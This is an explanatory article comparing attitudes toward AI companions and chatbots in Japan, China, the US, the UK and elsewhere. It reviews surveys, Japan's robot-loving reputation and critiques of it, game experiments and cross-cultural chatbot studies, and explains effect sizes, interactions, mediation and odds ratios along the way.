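# Attitudes toward AI companions and chatbots in Japan and other countries

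## AI companions, confiding, and how countries are compared

A chatbot is a program that converses with a person in text or speech. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, most new chatbots have run on generative AI, which composes each reply instead of picking one from a script. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support or romance, whether or not its maker built it for that. Some apps are built for this use. Replika, released in 2017, lets users name a character and choose whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner, and on Character.AI people talk to characters that other users have written. Muldoon and Mullally (2025), in *Me, myself and AI*, used app-traffic data for October 2025 to estimate that English-language companion apps had over 68 million monthly users, a figure that counts anyone who used several apps more than once.

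People in different countries seem to respond differently to AI companions and chatbots, and Japan often comes up in the discussion because of its reputation for being unusually fond of robots. It is unclear whether people in Japan really are more open to AI companions than people elsewhere. Much of the evidence on confiding in chatbots comes from studies of a single country, and it is also unclear what those studies can establish about other countries. Definitions are the first difficulty in answering either question.

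### Assistants that become companions

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend partly on how researchers define the term. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. They described an AI companion as a chatbot "specifically designed to provide emotional support, friendship and conversation" on a platform such as Replika or Character.AI, and 20.2% of respondents said they had used one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked about the purpose of use instead. In the survey behind its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 8% did so weekly. Both teams tried to mirror the UK population, so much of the gap presumably comes from the wording, since someone who talks through a break-up with ChatGPT would count only in AISI's survey. Definitions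 of "chatbot" also vary. Enock and Margetts told respondents to leave out voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, while Łukasik and Gut (2025) include them in *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on how people treat artificial agents.

The case for defining a companion by its use is that people don't always use chatbots as they are marketed. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) asked 202 heavy users, half of ChatGPT and half of Replika, to rank sixteen roles for their chatbot, with 16 as the top rank. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest (an average of 14.2) and Replika users ranked "friend" highest (13.0), much as the marketing would suggest. But Replika users ranked "assistant" as high as "partner" (both 10.0), and both groups ranked "advisor" near the top. Participants spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, so the figures describe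 enthusiasts rather than ordinary users.

People also underreport companionship when a survey makes them choose a label. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used terms like "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their most-used chatbot in their own words. Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. Some of that was role-play, which is partly fiction. Still, a survey that counts only self-declared companion users will miss many people, and it may miss more of them in a country where the label is more embarrassing.

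### Trust, use, comfort and confiding

Studies of openness to AI measure at least four things, which press coverage tends to treat as the same. Trust is the belief that AI is reliable, usually that its answers are accurate. Use is whether a person uses AI, how often and for what. Comfort is an attitude to AI companionship, which even people who have never tried a chatbot can report. Confiding, which psychologists call self-disclosure, is telling a person or chatbot personal facts or feelings that one would not tell everyone.

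Within one country, using AI companions and feeling comfortable confiding in them can be more common than trusting them. Muldoon and Mullally surveyed 1,160 people in the UK aged 18 to 24 for the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation. Four in five had interacted with an AI companion, half were comfortable discussing their mental health with a confidential one, and two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. Only one in four trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit". A journalist could accurately quote the survey as evidence of either enthusiasm or suspicion.

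A country could score high on general trust in AI and still have few people who would tell a chatbot a secret. Between 63% and 71% of Enock and Margetts's respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as elections, health and the law, but only 38% did so on personal relationships. Manoli and colleagues separated cognitive trust ("I would take [its] advice about school and work") from affective trust ("I am willing to admit my worst mistakes to [it]"). Replika and ChatGPT users had almost the same average cognitive trust (4.56 and 4.49), but Replika users had higher affective trust (5.74 against 4.03). Many people in a country could also use chatbots without confiding in them. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 92.7% had tried a chatbot, but only 31% of those who used one at least weekly turned to it for personal and emotional support even occasionally.

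People's comfort with AI companions depends heavily on the kind of interaction they are asked about. According to YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low*, 14% of Britons would be comfortable forming a long-term connection with an AI companion and 75% would be uncomfortable. Adults under 35 were the most familiar with the technology and also the most likely to be "very uncomfortable" (60%). Half of young adults would discuss their mental health with an AI companion, but accepting a conversation is different from accepting a lasting bond. Many comparisons between countries also use hypothetical scenarios. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, a news report on one such comparison, notes that participants might behave differently with a real chatbot.

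Confiding is a matter of degree. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a paper on how disclosure develops in conversations with AI, distinguishes four levels: public facts, preferences and habits, matters of personal meaning such as relationships and values, and emotional vulnerability. Telling a chatbot about a favourite food is disclosure but hardly confiding. Researchers also measure confiding in ways that cannot be converted into one another. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Shibuya (2026) counted the people in a Japanese survey who ticked the statement "I consulted about matters that I cannot tell others", which is a report of past behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used a rating scale of willingness to disclose, which can include people who are willing but have never had the occasion.

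When countries differ in these attitudes, researchers often explain the difference by anthropomorphism or animism. Anthropomorphism is attributing a mind, feelings or other human qualities to something that is not human. Animism is the belief that objects, places or natural things have a spirit or inner life. A person might believe that an old tree has a spirit without believing that it thinks or feels as people do. In their survey of chatbot users, Manoli and colleagues measured anthropomorphism with questions such as "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" and animism about technology with statements such as "Artificial beings contain a spirit." Replika users scored higher than ChatGPT users on both, but this doesn't show whether such beliefs draw people to companion apps or the apps encourage the beliefs.

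### Country and ancestry

People usually attribute national differences to culture, which is hard to measure with a questionnaire. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, a perspective article, treats culture as a group's common values, beliefs and norms. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, add practices, institutions and products such as films, and note that age groups, classes and professions have cultures too. In practice, researchers nearly always use country of residence or self-reported ancestry as a proxy for culture. Ge and colleagues used both, comparing respondents in China with European Americans and African Americans. Folk, Wu and Heine (2025), in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, began with 675 university students, whom they grouped by East Asian or European cultural background.

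People in Osaka and Ohio differ in heritage, but also in the language of the questionnaire, the apps available to them, the news they read about AI and how the survey company recruited them. All of these can contribute to a gap between countries. Comparing students of different ancestry within one country removes many of these differences, because the students share an app market, a language of instruction and often a campus. If a gap remains, something families pass down becomes a more likely cause.

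Comparisons by ancestry are also limited because a student's heritage may come from grandparents who emigrated decades ago, emigrants aren't a random sample of their home country's population, and a label like "East Asian" groups families from Japan with families from China and Korea. A result about ancestry can therefore support a cultural explanation while providing little information about people who live in Japan, whereas a result about residence describes them directly but doesn't establish the cause. Both kinds of comparison hide variation within groups. Ge and colleagues note, for instance, that people in some regions of China see themselves as more independent of others than people elsewhere in the country do.

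### Reading the results

Most comparisons report their findings in one of four statistical forms. The examples below use invented numbers, except where they name a study.

An effect size, written d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. Suppose people rate their comfort with AI companions on a scale from 1 to 7, the average is 4.0 in country A and 3.4 in country B, and the standard deviation in each country is 1.2. Then d = (4.0 − 3.4) / 1.2 = 0.5, which psychologists by convention call a medium effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from A will be more comfortable than a randomly chosen person from B only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries were identical. The effect size also doesn't measure where the averages fall on the scale, and in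 this example the more comfortable country is only at the neutral midpoint. In the study by Manoli and colleagues, Replika and ChatGPT users differed by d = 1.20 in affective trust and d = 0.05 in cognitive trust.

An interaction occurs when the size of one difference depends on another factor, such as country. For example, people in two countries might rate how much they would enjoy talking to a friend and to a chatbot, again from 1 to 7.

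| | Friend | Chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Country B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The gap between ratings of friends and the chatbot is one point wider in A than in B, and this difference is the interaction. Both countries rate the chatbot 4.5, so the interaction comes entirely from B's lower rating of friends and doesn't mean that people in B are keener on chatbots. The separate averages are therefore needed to interpret an interaction between country and type of partner. Comparing gaps does have an advantage, since if people in B habitually mark everything a point lower (one kind of response style), the subtraction removes that effect. Interactions can also involve factors other than country. Zhang and colleagues found that users who sought companionship from a chatbot reported lower well-being, and that the link was stronger among those who disclosed more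 to it.

Mediation analysis tests whether a third variable accounts for the link between two others. Suppose people in country B are 0.6 points more comfortable with AI companions than people in country A, and also score 1 point higher on anthropomorphism. If each extra point of anthropomorphism goes with 0.4 points more comfort among people in the same country, then anthropomorphism accounts for 0.4 points of the national difference (1 × 0.4), and the other 0.2 needs another explanation. Folk, Wu and Heine used anthropomorphism as a mediator in this way. When a survey questions people only once, this analysis cannot show the direction of influence, because the result would also be 0.4 if enjoying chatbots led people to see minds in them, instead of the reverse.

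Odds ratios compare groups on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether people have confided in a chatbot. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. If 20 of 100 people in country A have confided in a chatbot, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 40 of 100 in country B have, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.25, or about 2.7, although the share of people only doubled. For rare behaviour, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the shares, so 2 and 4 people in 100 give an odds ratio of 2.04. For common behaviour, the two can differ widely. Shares of 60% and 90% give an odds ratio of 6, although the second share is only 1.5 times the first.

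Among Enock and Margetts's weekly users, the odds of using a chatbot for personal and emotional support fell with age, with an odds ratio of 0.74 for each additional ten years (a ratio of 1 would mean no difference). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 0.68 to 0.80. At that ratio, if 31% of one age group used chatbots for support, about 25% of an otherwise similar group ten years older would.

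## Japan's reputation for liking robots and what earlier studies found

Japan has had a reputation for loving robots since at least the 1980s, when the writer Frederik Schodt called it the "Robot Kingdom". The country led the world in industrial robots, and its people seemed unusually ready to accept robots as companions. Later headlines, such as "Why Japanese Love Robots (And Americans Fear Them)" from 2010, spread the idea. The reputation concerns physical robots, and most research on it predates generative AI, so that research is only indirect evidence about attitudes toward chatbots. But researchers now apply earlier explanations of Japanese attitudes toward robots to AI in general, so it matters whether Japan's attitudes toward robots really differed from those of other countries.

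### Three explanations

In *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) gave history, religion and exposure as reasons why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners do. They grouped robots, algorithms and AI as "machines", and took their Asian examples mostly from China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

The historical argument is that early societies in East and West were probably animist, but their traditions diverged over the past 3,000 years. Many Eastern traditions went on treating humans, spirits and objects as parts of one natural world, while Western thinkers came to believe that humans have minds, rights and abilities that nothing else shares. Medieval Christians ranked everything in a "great chain of being", from rocks through plants, animals and humans up to angels and God. As religion lost influence, a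 secular belief in human superiority took its place. Yam and colleagues think this legacy could make people dislike machines for two reasons. People who draw a sharp line between humans and everything else will tend to see machines as outsiders, and people generally treat outsiders worse. Machines that match human abilities also threaten people's jobs and their sense of being special.

Most people today don't think about the great chain of being, so the argument depends on old beliefs having effects after people stop holding them. Yam and colleagues cite Talhelm and colleagues (2014), who linked differences in how people in China think today to whether their region traditionally grew rice or wheat. This is evidence that a way of life can affect how people think long afterward, but it doesn't establish that animism has affected attitudes to robots.

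The religious argument is more specific to Japan. In Shinto, kami (divine spirits) live in seas, mountains and flowers, and more than 80% of people in Japan take part in some Shinto practices. Some hold funerals for pets, and followers of the KonMari method of tidying greet their houses on entering. People used to these customs may not find it strange for a machine to have some kind of inner life. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) presents a separate argument based on Buddhism. According to the doctrine of anātman, or "no soul", everything arises from causes and conditions and nothing has a fixed self, so a robot doesn't lack any special essence that humans have. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in the 1980s that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. In Genesis, by contrast, God makes humans in his own image, so a devout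 Jew or Christian might see building a humanlike machine as usurping God's role. On this argument, the gap between countries should be widest for machines that resemble people, which presumably include chatbots that talk like a friend.

Exposure to robots, rather than ancient beliefs, could explain Japan's reputation for liking them. Children in Japan grow up with Astro Boy, a robot who fights crime, and Doraemon, a robotic cat who helps a young boy, while Hollywood produced *The Terminator*. The Japanese government has also promoted robots as a way to cope with an ageing population. Direct contact may matter too, since familiarity often leads to liking. Nomura and colleagues (2006) found that Japanese students who had seen real robots had less negative attitudes than those who hadn't. Li, Rau and Li (2010) found that Germans liked and trusted social robots, which are designed to interact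 with people, less than Chinese and Korean participants did, and attributed this to Germans having seen fewer of them.

Yam and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had not tested most of these mechanisms. Folk, Wu and Heine have since tested animism and anthropomorphism directly, in a study of Chinese, Japanese and American views of friendship with a chatbot.

### Is Japan's robot culture a modern invention?

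Some scholars think the tradition behind these explanations is partly a modern construction. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, drew on four months in a Japanese robotics institute in 2005, interviews with 25 researchers at other laboratories and later visits. She used the historian Eric Hobsbawm's idea of an invented tradition, a recent practice that people present as very old.

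One of her examples is the karakuri ningyo, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867). The organisers of the 2005 World Expo in Aichi displayed several at the entrance to the Robot Pavilion as forerunners of modern robots. But the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity before the 1960s, when they resurfaced as evidence against the claim that Japanese technology depended on foreign inventions. Popular images of robots in 1930s Japan also showed threatening machines arriving from abroad, which is hard to reconcile with an ancient affection for robots.

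Engineers have also linked robots to Japanese tradition. Takanori Shibata, who designed PARO, a therapeutic robot that resembles a baby seal, described it to Šabanović as a continuation of the craft traditions of his home town, Nanto. Each PARO comes with a birth certificate that gives Nanto as its birthplace, although Shibata also developed the robot in Tsukuba, Zurich and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another team taught its humanoid robot a folk dance, partly to preserve the dance and partly because the robot couldn't yet do the construction and household work they had planned for it.

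Government and industry had reasons to encourage the association between robots and tradition. The trade ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a major industry, and some planners preferred robots to immigrants as a solution to labour shortages. In *How Does Culture Travel?*, Zhang (2023) argues that the state, roboticists and consumers together created the idea of a uniquely Japanese lineage of social robots. *Staging the Robot*, based on ethnographic work in robotics laboratories in Japan and the UK in 2022–2023, argues that official and media accounts of care robots often overlook their intended users. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that the stereotype of an irrational Japanese enthusiasm for robots may reflect the attitudes of Western journalists more than those of Japanese people.

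The critics also doubt the animism explanation. A professor at Waseda University told Šabanović that people in Japan can easily accept that "mind can be in artificial things or in natural things". Many Japanese researchers told MacDorman and colleagues that Shinto animism was a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but "nobody admitted to believing in animism personally". Wagner (2009), whom Šabanović cites, argues that people outside Japan also treat advanced machines as if they were alive. In that case, animism can explain a difference between countries only if this tendency is stronger in Japan.

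Defenders of the cultural explanations can reasonably reply that a tradition can influence people even if it was invented recently. A child can love Doraemon without knowing the history of mechanical dolls. Beliefs can also matter without anyone professing them. MacDorman and colleagues accept that few people in Japan today believe literally in Shinto or Buddhism, but they argue that both were part of the background when Japan modernised, and that neither produced the resistance to science found among some Western believers. Šabanović herself doesn't dismiss Japan's robot culture as fake. In her view, people everywhere rebuild their culture as circumstances change, and roboticists are doing so openly.

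However, if comics and government campaigns created the affection for robots, as in the first of these replies, the explanation is exposure, and Shinto may add little. The critics' evidence is also limited, because it mostly concerns what officials and engineers tell the public. Šabanović interviewed researchers in English and recognised that speaking to a foreigner prompted them to explain their culture, though she found similar claims in their publications. None of this establishes how attitudes toward robots in Japan compare with those elsewhere.

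### Surveys of attitudes to robots

Early surveys gave little support to Japan's reputation for liking robots. MacDorman and colleagues summarise two comparisons by Bartneck and colleagues that used the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale. This questionnaire has separate parts on interacting with robots, their influence on society and the emotions people might feel during an interaction. In the 2005 study, Japanese participants were more concerned about robots' social influence than Chinese and Dutch participants were. The 2007 study added Mexican, German and American participants. Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were concerned about robots' effects on society and particularly about the emotional side of interacting with them.

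Bartneck and colleagues suggested that people in Japan see more robots and so know more about their shortcomings. Exposure is usually thought to make people like robots more, so it could explain either warmer or cooler attitudes in Japan. The researchers also recruited from groups with special interests, such as members of online robot forums, and enthusiasts in different countries may differ in ways that the general populations don't.

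Another weakness of questionnaires is that people may give the answers they think others expect. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) described "a great deal of confusion" in the literature and noted that earlier researchers had relied almost exclusively on self-reports. MacDorman and colleagues were an exception. They emailed random samples of academic staff at Indiana University in the US and Osaka University in Japan, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part. Participants rated robots and people in a questionnaire and took two implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words and pictures.

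In one of these tests, participants pressed one key for pictures of robots or weapons and another for pictures of humans or harmless objects. The pairing then switched, so that humans shared a key with weapons. Someone who is faster when robots and weapons share a key presumably associates the two more strongly. The other test replaced the weapons and harmless objects with unpleasant and pleasant words. Because 95% of the Japanese participants were men, compared with 52% of the Americans, the fairest comparison is between men.

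| Average among male academics | Japan | US |
|---|---|---|
| Experiences with robots (0 to 25) | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Prefer people (−3) or robots (+3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Feel cold (−5) or warm (+5) toward robots | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Feel cold (−5) or warm (+5) toward people | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Find robots threatening (−5) or safe (+5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Speed test: pleasant words go with humans (below 0) or robots (above 0) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
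| Speed test: weapons go with humans (below 0) or robots (above 0) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The Japanese men had much more experience with robots and were slightly more favourable to them in the questionnaire. But both groups clearly preferred people, and their preferences differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The test with pleasant words showed no difference between the countries. In the weapons test, both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the association was somewhat stronger among Americans. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that Japan doesn't have "robot mania", and that its economy, its large number of engineers and government policy explain its use of robots better than attitudes do.

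The speed tests can pick up associations from films and news that a person doesn't endorse, and staff at two universities are hardly typical of their countries. The results also complicate the exposure argument. Participants who said they were unfamiliar with robots felt warmer toward them than those who knew more (1.53 against 0.45), yet had a stronger preference for people. MacDorman and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar participants were picturing characters from popular culture, while some of the researchers who took part were thinking of laboratory equipment, which people can enjoy programming without feeling affection for it. A survey that asks about "robots" without describing one may therefore be comparing reactions to different things.

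Later studies did not support Japan's reputation for liking robots either. Haring and colleagues (2014) found that Japanese and European participants had similar attitudes to robots and levels of fear. The Japanese participants had seen more robots in the media but had less personal contact with them. Yam and colleagues cite this study as an exception to their own account. Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2021) reviewed 50 studies of culture and attitudes to robots. According to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), the review suggests that people in Japan and Korea encounter robots more often but see them less positively than people in countries such as the United States, Australia and France.

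The most recent comparison also found slightly lower acceptance of robots in Japan. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan, recruited through social media, email and an online panel of people who had signed up to answer surveys. Participants saw a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall and read a description of meeting it in public. Germans rated their acceptance of such robots in their city at 5.74 out of 7 on average, and Japanese participants at 5.44 (d of about 0.2). The Japanese reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and felt more emotionally threatened (3.19 against 2.38), though they also expected to enjoy the encounter slightly more (5.07 against 4.81). The two groups didn't differ reliably in how humanlike they wanted robots to be, although the religious argument implies that they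 should. The Germans also reported more experience with robots, so Japan's lead in exposure may not hold outside universities or may have disappeared.

Response style could account for some of this. On nearly every seven-point rating where the countries differed reliably, the Japanese average was closer to the midpoint of 4, for both good things, such as trust, and bad things, such as fear. People who avoid the ends of a scale would produce this pattern even if they felt the same as people in the other countries. The study doesn't support the idea that people in Japan are especially fond of robots, but it is only weak evidence that they are especially wary.

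### Imagined conversations and real choices

Two studies come closer to how people interact with chatbots. In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity*, Seaborn, Sawa and Watanabe (2024) asked 64 Americans and 71 Japanese people to write conversations with an ideal voice assistant about three situations: the weekend weather, interesting news, and a problem with a friend or co-worker that they wanted advice on. The researchers sorted the 282 usable dialogues by theme.

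The conversations Americans wrote were more personal. The researchers found signs of a deeper or longer-term relationship in 43% of the American dialogues and 21% of the Japanese ones. Americans also more often used the assistant as a sounding board for complaints and worries (35% against 22%) or had it give advice (37% against 25%). Japanese participants more often wanted the assistant to anticipate their needs (16% against 5%), which Seaborn and colleagues connect with the Japanese ideal of "reading the air". They also mention the custom of hiding private feelings out of politeness, which could explain why fewer Japanese dialogues were personal.

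Age is another possible explanation, since 30 of the 71 Japanese participants were 55 or older, compared with seven of the 64 Americans. Many of the Japanese dialogues were also only one line long, which leaves little room for anything personal. A person who is reserved with researchers might also write a reserved dialogue but still confide in a machine at home. When Seaborn and colleagues asked for activities to do with an assistant, the pattern was reversed. Nine of the 39 Japanese respondents suggested conversation, compared with four of the 34 Americans, and seven Japanese suggestions involved emotional needs such as loneliness, compared with one American suggestion. These numbers are too small to establish a difference. All the answers date from November 2021 and early November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so participants were imagining better versions of assistants like Siri and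 Alexa.

Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared their behavior with that of 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each participant played one round of a game against either another person or an AI agent, for points worth real money. In one of the games, the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player can then either share the gains, so that each gets 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

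The two countries differed in how second players treated an AI agent that had already taken the chance on them.

| Second players who shared the gains | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 66% | 56% |
| US | 75% | 34% |

Americans were far more willing to exploit the AI than a person. This gap was much smaller in Japan, and the difference between the two countries' gaps was statistically significant. The second game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Participants in Japan cooperated at almost the same rate with humans (41%) and AI agents (42%), whereas Americans cooperated less with the AI (36%) than with humans (49%). The gap was again larger among Americans, but this difference between the countries could have been due to chance.

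Karpus and colleagues' data support the claim that exploitation of machines is less common in Japan, but not their description of it as absent there. In the Trust game, second players in Japan shared with the AI ten percentage points less often than with humans. The researchers calculated that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they observed across both games.

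Cooperating with an AI is also different from trusting it, and Japanese participants were, if anything, less confident than Americans that the AI would cooperate. The clearer difference was in guilt. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 among Americans. To explain this, Karpus and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. That would fit the animism argument, but they consider it speculative and offer two alternatives that don't require people to see a mind in the machine. People in Japan may care more about their reputation even when only a machine is involved, or they may be more inclined to imagine a human who gains or loses through the AI.

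## Chinese, Japanese and American views of friendship with a chatbot

Karpus and colleagues measured how people treat an AI agent when money is at stake, which is quite different from befriending one. The most direct comparison of attitudes to friendship with a chatbot is a 2025 paper by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*. Earlier research on robots was too mixed for them to make a clear prediction.

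The first study compared 675 university students in Canada by ancestry, either East Asian or European. The second compared 984 adults by country of residence: 360 Americans, 310 Japanese and 314 Chinese. Unlike many comparisons of "East" and "West", it separates China from Japan.

### What participants did

Participants rated how enjoyable a warm conversation would be with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. They then all read the same text exchange, labeled either as a conversation between two people or as one between a person and a chatbot. They gave their reactions, including how much they approved of the bond and how much it unnerved them.

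The ratings of friends and strangers serve as a baseline to adjust for people who rate everything low. The reading task also has a control, since the two versions differ only in their label. Any difference in how readers respond must therefore come from what they believe about who wrote the text.

Other research suggests that such beliefs matter a good deal. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in online exchanges designed to build a relationship quickly, with replies from either human partners or a language model. In emotionally engaging exchanges, the model created more closeness than the human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human.

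The first task measures how much pleasure people expect for themselves, and the second measures how they judge someone else's attachment. A person can be positive about one and negative about the other, much as someone can enjoy an evening of gambling and still worry about a friend who gambles every night.

### Students in Canada

Both groups of students expected to enjoy talking to a friend far more than to a chatbot. The gap was d = 1.60 among students of East Asian descent and d = 2.85 among students of European descent. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a friend would be higher than a random rating of a chatbot about 87% of the time in the first group and 98% in the second. The East Asian students were more open to chatbots only in that they preferred people less strongly.

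Greater disagreement among the East Asian students would shrink their effect size even if the average gap were the same, so the figures of 2.85 and 1.60 do not show that one preference was nearly twice as strong as the other. The groups did differ on other measures. PsyPost reports that East Asian students were also less uncomfortable with the idea of other people bonding with AI.

East Asian students born in Canada gave the imagined conversation with a chatbot a lower average rating than those born elsewhere (2.56 versus 2.83). This would be expected if families who emigrate gradually adopt the attitudes of the society around them. Ancestry alone can't explain the difference, because both groups are East Asian.

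The two groups differ in more than their values, though. Students who grew up in East Asia may have met social chatbots earlier. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports 660 million users for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot popular in China, and 2.5 million active users for Replika. The two figures don't count the same thing, but the difference is very large. The students born abroad may also have come from a different mix of countries. If more of them were from China, for example, the birthplace gap could be partly a gap between Chinese and other East Asian families. This is plausible because the Chinese and Japanese adults in the second study gave quite different answers.

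### Adults in Japan, China and the United States

Chinese respondents were the most favourable to chatbots of the three groups. The Japanese results depended on the question. Relative to their ratings of people, Japanese respondents expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than Americans did, in line with the results from Canada. But when they judged someone else's bond with a chatbot, the effect of the label on their approval was not reliably different from its effect among Americans. If the two countries were identical, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time (interaction p = .367).

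A high p-value doesn't establish that the countries are the same. If half of each country's respondents read each version of the exchange, a rough calculation suggests that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the label's effect, and it could easily have missed a smaller one. The result rules out a large Japanese advantage in approval, but not a modest difference in either direction.

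Japanese respondents were also more unnerved than Americans overall, across both the exchange between two people and the one with a chatbot, so the difference isn't evidence of a particular dislike of chatbots. People in Japan may find a warm conversation between people they don't know too intimate, as Seaborn and colleagues noted that politeness there can mean hiding private feelings. A translated questionnaire might also use a stronger or weaker word for "unnerved". Either way, the finding doesn't fit well with the idea that people in Japan are relaxed about chatbots as companions.

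News coverage left out most of this. PsyPost's headline referred to "East Asians", and its article summarized the second study as finding that Chinese and Japanese adults had more positive attitudes than Americans toward conversations between humans and chatbots. This fairly describes the Chinese respondents and Japanese expectations of enjoyment, but not Japanese approval of other people's bonds with chatbots.

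In a larger survey, Japanese views were also closer to those in the United States than to those in a Chinese-speaking society. According to GMA's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance*, YouGov asked 9,912 people in six economies whether "AI intimacy companions", which ranged from chatbots to sex dolls, would improve connection and sexual wellbeing over the next decade.

| Economy | Share who thought AI companions would improve connection and sexual wellbeing |
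|---|---|
| Indonesia | 50% |
| Hong Kong | 34% |
| Japan | 24% |
| United States | 20% |
| Germany | 15% |
| Britain | 9% |

A YouGov representative described the results as a contrast between Western and Asian audiences, and all three Asian populations do rank above all three Western ones. But Japan is only four points above the United States, a smaller gap than some within each group, since Japan is ten points below Hong Kong and the United States is eleven above Britain. The survey is only loosely comparable with the work of Folk and colleagues, because Hong Kong does not represent mainland China and people who are wary of sex dolls may have no objection to a friendly chatbot. Still, in both studies Japan is somewhat more favourable than the United States and less favourable than its neighbours.

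### Anthropomorphism as the explanation

Folk and colleagues attribute much of the difference between countries to anthropomorphism. They suggest that people in China and Japan are more inclined to see humanlike qualities in technology, so talking with a chatbot feels more natural to them and they expect to enjoy it more. This explanation is close to the religious one proposed by Yam and colleagues, with anthropomorphism linking old traditions to present-day attitudes. Folk and colleagues regard their results as consistent with the idea that cultures with historically animistic religions are "more likely to humanize robots in the present day".

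The second study best supports this account. Chinese respondents scored highest on anthropomorphism of technology, followed by Japanese and then American respondents. Chinese respondents were also the most favourable to chatbots, so the two orderings broadly match. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* similarly reports that Chinese participants anthropomorphised a service robot more than Americans did and rated it warmer, although the two groups rated its competence about equally.

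Anthropomorphism explains the Japanese answers to the reading task less well. If it raises approval of someone else's bond with a chatbot, approval should be higher in Japan than in the United States. If approval is no higher in Japan, either anthropomorphism doesn't affect this kind of approval or something else there lowers it by about as much. Anthropomorphism could still explain why people in Japan expect to enjoy chatbots, but it would not explain Japanese attitudes to AI companionship as a whole.

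The evidence from the first study is weaker. Its mediation analysis relied on a single item about anthropomorphism, which is a noisy measure of something as broad as the tendency to see minds in machines. Folk and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. If a researcher tried ten unrelated items on which two groups did not really differ, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual test for statistical significance. Nothing suggests that Folk and colleagues searched in this way, but a post hoc result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next study. Their second study partly addresses this concern, since it did find national differences in anthropomorphism.

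Animism had less support as an explanation. In the first study, students in Canada of East Asian and European descent did not differ in animism. The religious argument implies that students of East Asian descent should be more animistic, and should therefore anthropomorphize chatbots more and enjoy them more. Defenders of the argument could reply that young people whose families emigrated are not the best group in which to look for Shinto or folk beliefs.

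*Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* found that East Asian participants scored slightly higher on animism than Western participants. The study recruited 54 people from Japan, 99 from Korea, 81 from Germany and 79 from the United States, and asked how much they agreed with statements about spirits, such as one about a spirit living in the sea. The difference between East and West accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers (d of roughly 0.24). Because the study had so few Japanese participants and grouped them with the Koreans, it can't show where Japan alone stands.

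The same researchers found that the link between animism and views of robots differed between countries. Participants looked at scenes of iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, doing everyday activities. They rated how well a mechanical description ("iCub is scanning the environment") and a mental one ("iCub is interested in these objects") fitted each scene. They also placed the robot on a line between pictures of a robot and a human. Among the Germans and Americans, people with stronger animist beliefs tended to place iCub nearer the human end. Among the Japanese and Koreans, they tended to prefer the mental descriptions but did not see iCub as any more human.

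| Share of variation that the model explained | Germany and US | Japan and Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the robot nearer to humans | 12.9% | 0.2% |
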